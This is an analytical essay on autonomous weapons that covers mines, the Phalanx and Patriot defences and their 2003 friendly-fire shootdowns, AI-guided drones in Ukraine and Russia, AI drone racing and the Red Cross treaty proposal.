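Mines are a useful precedent only if they share with autonomous weapons the features that led states to ban them, and there is a good argument that they do. Once a soldier has armed a mine, it attacks without anyone's approval when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A person-seeking drone follows the same sequence, with a camera instead of a pressure plate and a trained classifier instead of a spring. If mines are objectionable because nobody decides on the particular death, these drones are objectionable for the same reason, however good their cameras are.

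It is less clear whether a mine meets the formal definition of an autonomous weapon. A pressure plate does not identify its target, so a mine would fall outside the narrower wording that some states want. Even under the majority's wording, a fuse that any footstep can trigger arguably does not select a target. This matters more for which treaty covers mines than for the moral comparison.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the mine's real fault is that it cannot tell combatants from civilians, whereas a sensor-guided weapon might. Software could in principle distinguish a rifle from a hoe and hold fire when a child appears. A drone's battery also runs out, so it does not lie in a field for decades. If the objection to mines is that they kill the wrong people, it applies less to autonomous weapons as sensors improve, and banning those weapons could push armies towards artillery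 that kills more civilians.

The Ottawa Convention gives this reply only partial support. A mine with a camera that exploded only near armed soldiers would still be illegal, because it would be "designed to be exploded by the presence" of a person. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, although a pressure plate cannot distinguish a troop carrier from a school bus. The inability to discriminate therefore cannot fully explain why some mines are banned and others are not. But the drafters in 1997 were not thinking of mines with cameras, so their wording is weak evidence of whether they would have wanted to ban them.

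The exemption for charges that a soldier sets off is also ambiguous, because the soldier both decides whether to fire and can see whether the person on the path is a fighter or a child. A tripwire can do neither, so the drafters did not have to choose which of the two matters. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to leave a killing to a machine can support the mine ban, and so can someone who objects only to bad targeting. They would disagree about a drone that could tell fighters from civilians as well as a sentry can.

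However well a drone distinguishes civilians from combatants, it is worse than a mine in one respect, because it moves around searching for people. A mine stays where it is, so an army can map it and villagers can learn to avoid the field. The time limits in amended Protocol II would be fairly easy to apply to drones, but its fencing requirement would not.

The mine ban was also easier to write than a rule about discrimination would be, because nobody has to test whether a pressure plate can tell civilians from combatants. A discrimination rule for drones would require regulators to decide how many mistakes are too many and in what conditions to count them. A ban based on a weapon's target and trigger avoids those measurements, but it would also forbid a drone that made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced.

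## Ship and missile defences: faster than people and widely accepted

Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon that can find a target, choose it and fire without anyone approving the shot. It serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, and few governments object to it. On land, the US Army's Patriot, which launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can work in much the same way. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most states have given up the anti-personnel mine, a much simpler device, but armies and navies have kept these defences, which react faster than any human gunner.

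### From search to kill assessment

Phalanx does by itself what several systems on a ship usually do. Its radar searches around the ship, and when it detects something, the computer uses the object's course and speed to determine whether it is a threat. If it is, Phalanx tracks the object and fires. The radar then shows whether the target is still flying, and Phalanx either fires again or goes back to searching. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), so it would empty its magazine in about 21 seconds.

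In automatic mode, the crew decide when to switch the gun on and can order it to stop, but the computer selects the target, opens fire and assesses the result. In manual mode, the computer does everything up to recommending fire, and the operator then fires the gun.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a crewed control station and several launchers. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, partly by how it flies. A person or the software must then decide whether it is hostile and whether to shoot. Hawley (2017), who has more than 35 years of experience with such systems, much of it as an army psychologist, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

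Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Nothing friendly was likely to be that high, and in a nuclear war a false alarm would have mattered little. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. When the army first fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles and came home impressed by it.

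### How many seconds a crew has

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile clears the curve of the Earth. From a height *h*, the distance to the horizon is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the air, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12√*h*. For an antenna 15 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the two horizons add up:

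4.12 × (√15 + √5) ≈ 25 km

At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds. It covers the last 2 km, roughly the range at which Phalanx engages, in less than 7 seconds. A supersonic missile at 900 metres a second would cover the full distance in 28 seconds and the last 2 km in just over 2. The ship may have less warning than this, because waves can hide a low-flying missile from its radar for part of the way.

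Suppose an operator needs five seconds to read the display, judge the threat and press a button. If the request for approval comes when the slower missile is 2 km away, the missile will be 500 m away when the gun starts firing. Even a good hit at that distance may shower the ship with fragments and burning fuel.

The operator could approve fire on a single missile earlier, while it is crossing the first 23 km, which is a fair argument for using manual mode when the threat is light. Against many missiles, there would not be enough time. At five seconds each, twenty approvals would take 100 seconds, longer than the 84 available, and supersonic missiles would leave time for only five. Phalanx may also have to fire at the same missile more than once, so requiring a person to approve every burst would mean making several decisions in the last few seconds. The crew could approve all the bursts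 in advance, but that is nearly the same as switching on automatic mode.

The destroyer USS Gravely came close to this situation in the Red Sea in January 2024. A cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, got within a nautical mile before Phalanx shot it down, as a defence official confirmed to Navy Times (2024). American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more without needing Phalanx, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km an hour, close to the assumption above. At that speed, a crew has about 42 seconds left when the missile is eight miles away and about five when it is one mile away. The official would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had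 not stopped the missile.

Such attacks are still common. Another destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment to the Middle East (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*).

### The Tornado

These weapons have also hit the wrong targets. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. An officer had given the firing order too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. Both crew members ejected and survived.

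Errors involving Patriot were deadlier. On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a long chain of causes.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, although the battery's crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might have, and the descending jet met those criteria. The battery then sent a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted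 code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's crew also lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew launched the missile themselves. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, although Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

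### The F/A-18

Eleven days later Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports, from the official summary, that operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

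In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and the radar was not tracking the jet. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile, so its seeker locked on to the nearby F/A-18.

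In the official version people made a wrong decision, whereas in Hawley's nobody decided to fire. If Hawley is right, the operators also had less reason to be reassured by their agreement with one another. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes how two similar radars in the same operating mode can produce a "ghost" missile while tracking a single real object. If the radars cause the error, a second battery that reports the same missile adds little evidence that it is real.

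### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. People affected by it stop checking for errors, or accept whatever the machine recommends. The general who commanded the army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone who has watched the system make no mistakes all day is poorly prepared to overrule it in that minute.

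Friendly aircraft also outnumbered enemy missiles so heavily that even an accurate machine's warnings could often be wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the month-long campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was roughly one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of its eleven engagements. When real missiles are this rare, operators should doubt a missile warning much more than the machine's overall accuracy suggests, but their training had taught them the opposite.

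Years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened other skills too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which acknowledged that officers had lost some of their ability to keep track of everything in the air. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### What changed afterwards

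After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force required the batteries to get its permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire. Nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

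Later changes were less drastic. The army added satellite radio links and better identification software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. It also included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British inquiry led to recommendations that aircraft test their identification signal after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of any failure.

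The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery does. That is sensible when there is time, but it helps only if the operators are good at using that control. When the army tested upgraded Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors of the same sort were "all-too-frequent". Hawley was still reporting such errors in tests in 2017.

### Should the law ban weapons for being too fast?

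The 2003 deaths are a serious argument for banning any weapon that acts faster than people can check it. But such a ban would cover Phalanx, and a navy that obeyed it would have to let some missiles hit its ships. The Defense Science Board also counted eight certain Patriot interceptions and one probable one against the nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Nobody can say how many people they would have killed, though a single Scud that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991 killed 28 American soldiers.

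A ban wouldn't end friendly fire either, because people make the same mistakes without an automatic mode. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in December 2024 and narrowly missed a second aircraft. Three American F-15s went down over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on them. On 4 December 2026 the United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). These cases don't show whether people or machines err more often, because nobody has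 counted how often each got it right.

The need for speed justifies an automatic response to an attack that is already under way, but not much more. A supporter of the ban could object that armies will stretch this argument, because an army facing automatic defences will say that its attack drones must be automatic too, or they will never get through. But an army planning an attack can usually choose when to launch it, and so has time for a person to look at the target, whereas a ship's crew cannot choose when a missile arrives.

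### Why most states accept these weapons

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) notes that at least 89 militaries use air defences with some automatic functions. Governments seldom treat these systems as a problem because they assume that people keep them within strict limits. The weapons target objects, stay with the ship or base they protect, run automatically for short periods and have a crew watching. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts some of these systems from its special review, and the Red Cross would require similar limits on the autonomous weapons it does not want to ban.

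These limits constrain the systems less than they appear to. Restricting targets to objects still allows attacks on aircraft with people in them, and Bode and Watts's cases include three airliners that air-defence crews shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. A Patriot launcher may stand still, but its missiles reach far beyond the base. An engagement lasts seconds, but the crew may wait for weeks with the system switched on, long enough for their attention to fade.

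Bode and Watts object most to the claim that people supervise these systems. They argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that by accepting this in air defence, states have quietly lowered the standard of human control for all weapons. They would require operators to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its output. The crew that shot down the Tornado arguably met none of these conditions. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so they can show how supervision fails but not how often.

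A better reason to accept Phalanx is that speed and course are nearly enough to identify its main target, since no ferry or airliner approaches a warship just above the water at 300 metres a second. Patriot had the harder task of telling missiles from friendly jets, and it sometimes failed.

### The same software on a border or in a harbour

An army could put a gun with similar software on a tower beside a land border and set it to fire at anyone who approaches. The gun would still stay in one place, but most of the other reasons for accepting ship and missile defences would no longer apply. It would target people and have to run day and night for years, and its supervisor would be bored for even longer stretches than a Patriot crew. Speed and course would no longer help identify threats, because a soldier, a shepherd and a refugee all walk at about the same pace.

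Speed also no longer justifies autonomy when the targets are boats or people on foot. The distances for these targets in the table are assumptions, but the differences are large enough that they would remain under quite different assumptions.

| What is approaching | Speed | Distance when detected | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 84 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 25 km | 28 seconds |
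| Speedboat in open water | 20 m/s | 2 km | 100 seconds |
| Speedboat that turns out of harbour traffic | 20 m/s | 300 m | 15 seconds |
| Person on foot | 1.4 m/s | 1 km | 12 minutes |

Twelve minutes is enough time for a guard to look through the camera, shout a warning and decide whether to fire. An army that automates the decision does so to save on guards or to spare them from making it. Both are weaker reasons for automation than having only five seconds before a missile arrives.

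A crowded harbour is more difficult, because the threat there can be sudden and hard to recognise. A boat packed with explosives can sail among the ferries and fishing boats until it turns towards a warship, leaving the crew perhaps 15 seconds to respond. The current version of Phalanx can fire at small fast boats, although the U.S. Navy describes the automatic sequence only for missiles and fast aircraft. If a crew let the gun engage boats automatically, it might kill a family whose boat had jammed steering. Every second of firing would send 50 rounds across the water, and those that missed would land in the port. The crew could leave the gun in automatic mode against anything at missile speed and require a person's approval for boats, accepting some danger to the ship.

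Shooting at a correct target above a town can still endanger the people below. On 9 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an explosion over a residential area of Bahrain injured 32 people, including children. Bahrain and the United States first blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later said that a Patriot had intercepted the drone there, Reuters reported (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and noted the absence of drone debris. Whichever mode the battery was in, the people below faced the risk of an interceptor exploding over their homes. A commander who puts such a battery near a town has to weigh that risk against the harm that drones and missiles would do if nobody fired at them.

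## Drones that select and strike targets without a pilot

Unlike a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, an attack drone flies out to where its targets are. Russia and Ukraine have put AI guidance on large numbers of these drones since 2025, and news reports tend to call them all autonomous. Most still attack a target that a person picked. A few probably select their own, but an observer may find it hard to tell which, because the same camera and computer can be used to follow a chosen target or to select one.

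### Four functions

Some drones, such as Israel's Harpy, home in on radar signals. The Harpy, a design several decades old, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the type of signal but not the particular radar. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, although it contains little that anyone would call AI. States that want the word "identify" in the definition could dispute this, because matching a signal is only a minimal form of identification.

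Many newer drones can stay locked on a target that a person chose. The pilot flies by video, marks a truck on the screen and lets go of the controls, and the software steers towards the truck even if the radio link fails. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But the pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack. At 100 km an hour, the drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for the truck to pull up beside a bus.

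A commander may also choose only a type of target and an area, such as armoured vehicles in a certain valley, and leave the drone's software to identify and attack individual targets. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon under either version of the definition.

A drone that finds and attacks people works in the same way as one that hunts tanks, and the definition treats the two alike. Whether the law should also treat them alike is the main question in the Red Cross proposal. The software's task is harder when the targets are people, because a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, whereas a tank is still a tank when its crew surrenders.

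| Function | Who or what picks the particular target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing on a radar signal | The drone's receiver, or a person who aims it at a known radar | Yes if it searches an area, no if a person aims it |
| Keeping lock on a chosen target | A person | No |
| Finding a target within a set class | Software | Yes |
| Finding and attacking people | Software | Yes |

An owner can move a drone from one row of this table to another by changing its software, so an inspector who takes the drone apart may learn its capabilities but not how it operated.

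### Libya, 2020

The most famous case of a drone said to have hunted people by itself comes from Libya. In 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya (2021) reported that drones pursued the retreating troops and their supply convoys. It described the attackers as remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. According to the panel, the Kargu-2's programming let it attack without a data link to an operator.

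The panel did not state that a machine had chosen to attack a human being, though many news reports took the passage as the first such case. Because of the "or", piloted aircraft could have made any given strike. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, and an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 manually. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack, and if one did happen, the target may have been a lorry rather than a person.

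The "significant casualties" in the panel's text are Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles, but readers understandably took the phrase to mean dead soldiers. The Verge read it that way in a 2021 article, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, though it also pointed out that the panel never says outright that the weapons killed anyone.

The manufacturer of the Kargu-2 denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The denial deserves limited weight because the company's product had just appeared in a report on embargo violations. It remains unknown whether a drone attacked a person in Libya without human approval.

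### How jamming removes the pilot

A remotely piloted drone needs radio to send video to its pilot and receive commands, and a jammer blocks these signals with noise. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, came away "a bit disillusioned" and complained that jamming easily stopped the drones. AI guidance then spread to Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and to its longer-range ones in 2026.

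Software takes over the pilot's work in stages. If jamming starts near the target, software that stays locked on the target can finish the attack. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, a drone can find its way by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. The Ukrainian government says its long-range drones do this, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). But if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, neither technique is enough, and the army can either abandon the flight or let software choose what to hit.

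An army that lets software choose targets no longer needs the radio, which adds cost and gives the enemy something to jam. Russia's V2U attack drone seems to have gone through this last stage within months. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the units Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no means of communication. An army can go through all these stages without ever deciding that machines should choose targets, because each stage only replaces something the enemy has already disrupted.

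Armies have other ways around jamming, though. Some drones trail an optical cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable is heavy, which reduces how much explosive a drone can carry and how long it can fly, according to CSIS. A front-line Ukrainian pilot who called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" told Euromaidan Press that cable-guided drones would become more common. These drones suit short flights, but for a target 200 km away, a person can usually stay involved only through a satellite link, which some Russian drones reportedly have.

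### What the two armies have fielded

Most of the evidence comes from the two armies, their suppliers and analysts who talk to them, so it matters who vouches for what.

The clearest evidence is on drones that stay locked on a target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a Ukrainian drone that takes over from its pilot for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, and its founder's remark that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective" is a sales pitch. In the test, which a reporter watched, the pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. This showed that the function works on one car with no enemy present.

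Russia's Molniya does much the same at a lower price. Volunteers first built the foam and plywood aircraft in garages, and Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025. Once the operator has marked a target, the software follows whatever moves and stands out from the background. It does not classify the object, so it would follow a marked ambulance just as it would a marked tank.

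The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 km, is harder to classify. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months of 2026, around 110 a day, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). An unnamed defence source told the defence publication Janes that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes also reports that the drone's tracking system can detect and engage targets autonomously. If nobody approves the target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon in mass use, but "AI targeting" could also mean that software proposes a target and a person confirms it.

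A Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass agreed that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly autonomously, meaning that they follow programmed routes. A drone can do that without choosing its target.

The evidence for autonomy is strongest for the V2U, which CSIS concludes is "likely" fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found that it carries a computer powerful enough for image recognition, reportedly with software trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. This is better evidence than the missing modem, which shows only that nobody could steer the drone, since it might have been flying to fixed coordinates. The specialists have also seen the drones select targets on their own, and CSIS writes that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. As a party to the war, Ukraine has reasons to publicise such findings, but the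 physical evidence would be difficult to explain otherwise. If the software does attack when it detects human activity, the V2U also belongs in the last row of the table of functions.

| Drone | User | Reported scale | What it does without a pilot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupynis | Ukraine | Dozens of units | Keeps lock | Test that NPR watched |
| Molniya-2 | Russia | About 2,200 launches in one month | Keeps lock | Open sources and interviews, CSIS |
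| Hornet | Ukraine | Over 10,000 in three months | Tracks and engages, perhaps also selects | Unnamed source, Rozouvan |
| V2U | Russia | Unclear | Probably selects targets | Ukrainian examination of recovered drones, CSIS |

Manufacturers have claimed more autonomy than outside analysts have confirmed. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone took credit for hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, and reports of the Lancet's improved guidance suggested that AI had steered the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had flown it. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has advertised coordinated swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it had fielded one.

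CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian AI systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. The report predates the Hornet campaign, so that conclusion may no longer hold. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has since warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

### Hit rates

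AI-guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones, according to a Breaking Defense (2025) account of CSIS research on Ukraine. This ratio is rough and dates from early 2025, when only about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought had such guidance. Scarce new equipment often goes to more skilled units, which would inflate the difference. The ratio must also depend heavily on jamming, since a good pilot with a clear signal has less to gain from the software.

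Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025, and that this could easily mean a twelvefold increase in killing power. Guidance alone would not produce that increase, because making half of a fixed number of drones three or four times as likely to hit would raise total hits to only 2 to 2.5 times the old level. The rest would have to come from buying more drones.

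More recent accounts mostly report launches rather than hits. A fair comparison would send both kinds of drone against similar targets under the same jamming and count every miss, but neither army has much reason to publish such a comparison. Even a reliable hit rate would not settle the legal question, because it measures how often a drone hits what it aimed at and would include a strike on a school bus if the drone had targeted it.

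### Drone racing

Drone racing shows how good narrow AI has become at flying. Human racers wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates, often at more than 100 km an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes Swift, a system from the University of Zurich and Intel that was the first AI to match the best human racers.

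Swift flew with a camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer. One part of the software found the gates and worked out the drone's position, and another turned that position into commands. The second part learned by trial and error in a simulator, which rewarded it for progress towards the next gate. The researchers then recorded real flights to measure the simulator's errors, corrected them and trained the software further.

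Three champion pilots had a week to practise on the seven-gate track with drones of the same weight and power as the autonomous drone, Swift. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human one. Swift's reaction delay was about 40 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 100 km an hour travels about one metre. Expert pilots have a delay of about 220 milliseconds, in which the same drone travels about six metres.

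Eight of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with a gate or with the opponent. Unlike human pilots, Swift could not recover from a crash and could fail if the light changed so much that the track no longer looked as it had in training.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 that the university had not organised. The drone had a single forward camera and no outside tracking system, and it beat three human world champions in a row. DeGeurin calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international race (*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, 2026).

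The Delft drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds. Human pilots who finished in other rounds took roughly 19 to 24 seconds. The results give no finishing times for the three pilots it beat or for either drone in the final, so the margins are unclear. Human pilots knocked out at least two other AI drones in the quarter-finals. The most reliable version of the Delft team's software still failed on about one flight in nine, mostly because of hardware or development problems.

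People have since beaten AI drones. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's AI drone in a best-of-nine final in January 2026. They had four wins each when the AI drone clipped a gate in the last race and failed to recover (DroneDJ, 2026). The best AI drones are now faster than champion pilots but still crash in ways that champions often avoid.

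Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that the American weapons company Anduril founded a race for AI drones only, which drew about 3,000 teams in 2026. Anduril uses the race to find engineers, and the winners can expect a job offer. In the semi-final, a Kazakh team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate.

### Why flying well is not judging well

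Racing suits machine learning unusually well because developers can train software in a simulator for as long as they like and time each attempt to see whether it improved. The Delft drone knew the size and shape of the gates and had a map of where they stood. In war, targets may be disguised, and people who were lawful targets may surrender, after which they may not be attacked.

A weapon that chooses targets has none of these advantages. Fighters hide, wear civilian clothes or put up decoys. Telling whether a man with a shovel is digging a trench or a vegetable bed may require knowing what he did an hour earlier, and a reaction time of 40 milliseconds does not help when the camera image lacks that information. An army may also never learn who died in a strike, so it has no reliable record of errors for training the software.

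Better flying has some humanitarian value. A drone that loses its signal may come down on a house, and one that stays locked on its target is more likely to hit the gun it was aimed at. But winning a drone race does not show that software recognises fighters better than soldiers do. That claim would need its own tests, on images that include farmers, medics and people surrendering.

Under Aguirre's scheme, a regulator could mistake a drone's skill at flying for skill at identifying targets. A drone that flies as well as a champion pilot but recognises people badly would reach tier 2 on its flying alone, and its maker could fill much of the safety case with impressive flight data. The regulator would have to insist on separate evidence of how well the drone identifies targets.

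### One error in thousands of drones

One way low cost changes the risk is that many drones can run the same program and share its faults. Suppose that human pilots attack the wrong thing once in every hundred flights, independently of one another. Over 10,000 flights, about as many as the Hornets made in three months, they would make around 100 wrong attacks, nearly always between 70 and 130. Then suppose that a software update has a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing a fault that makes every drone attack the wrong thing on every flight. The expected number of wrong attacks is still 100, but the actual number would be either zero or 10,000.

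Real faults would be less extreme. A program might mistake one model of delivery van for an army truck. Only drones that met such a van would go wrong, and commanders might notice after the first few strikes. But a drone without a radio sends back no pictures. If the army relies on footage to learn what its drones hit, commanders would get no warning, and the drones could go on killing van drivers for weeks.

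People also make shared mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had all learned to trust the same machine. But software faults are easier to correct, because an engineer who finds one can fix it in every drone that has not yet taken off, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one at a time. An army would benefit from this only if it tested updates before using them, kept some drones on the older version and recorded each drone's sensor data. All three are harder to do with disposable weapons during a war.

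### Spread to armed groups

The other danger is that people outside regular armies can obtain these weapons. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Volunteers built them from simple materials and civilian electronics. The V2U reportedly runs a widely available image-recognition program on a commercial Nvidia computer. The Delft racing drone used a computer from the same product family.

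Controls on parts have not worked well even against Russia, which is heavily sanctioned. Analysts identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones, and CSIS found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. An armed group that wants a hundred drones needs far fewer parts than Russia does, and can buy them as a hobbyist would. Aguirre's caps on computation would not help either, since programs this small fall far below them.

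Governments may also supply finished weapons. A UN panel of experts found that Turkey had supplied advanced drones to one side of the civil war in Libya, in breach of an arms embargo that the panel called "totally ineffective".

An armed group would still struggle to build a drone that reliably identifies soldiers, because that takes suitable training images and a lot of testing. A group that doesn't care whom it kills doesn't need that reliability. Software that only keeps a drone locked on a target chosen by a person is even easier to build, and it would let an attacker strike a politician's car after bodyguards had jammed the signal. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

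## The Red Cross proposal: ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that helps governments prepare new rules of war. It has asked states since 2015 to limit autonomous weapons, but for six years it left open whether the limits should be binding. In May 2021 it recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people (ICRC, 2021). Armies could keep all other autonomous weapons, with limits on how they use them.

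The proposal would therefore ban a drone that hunts people but still allow a ship's gun that fires at missiles. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the position was "potentially game-changing", because the ICRC's views had greatly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. JURIST reported in *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) that the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had repeated both demands in August 2026. The UN draft of July 2026 kept a version of the ban on unpredictable weapons but omitted the ban on targeting people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked negotiators to add the omitted ban.

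### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes treaty wording that would ban an autonomous weapon unless its user could understand, predict and explain how it would work in any normal circumstances, especially what would make it attack. The user would also have to be able to limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.

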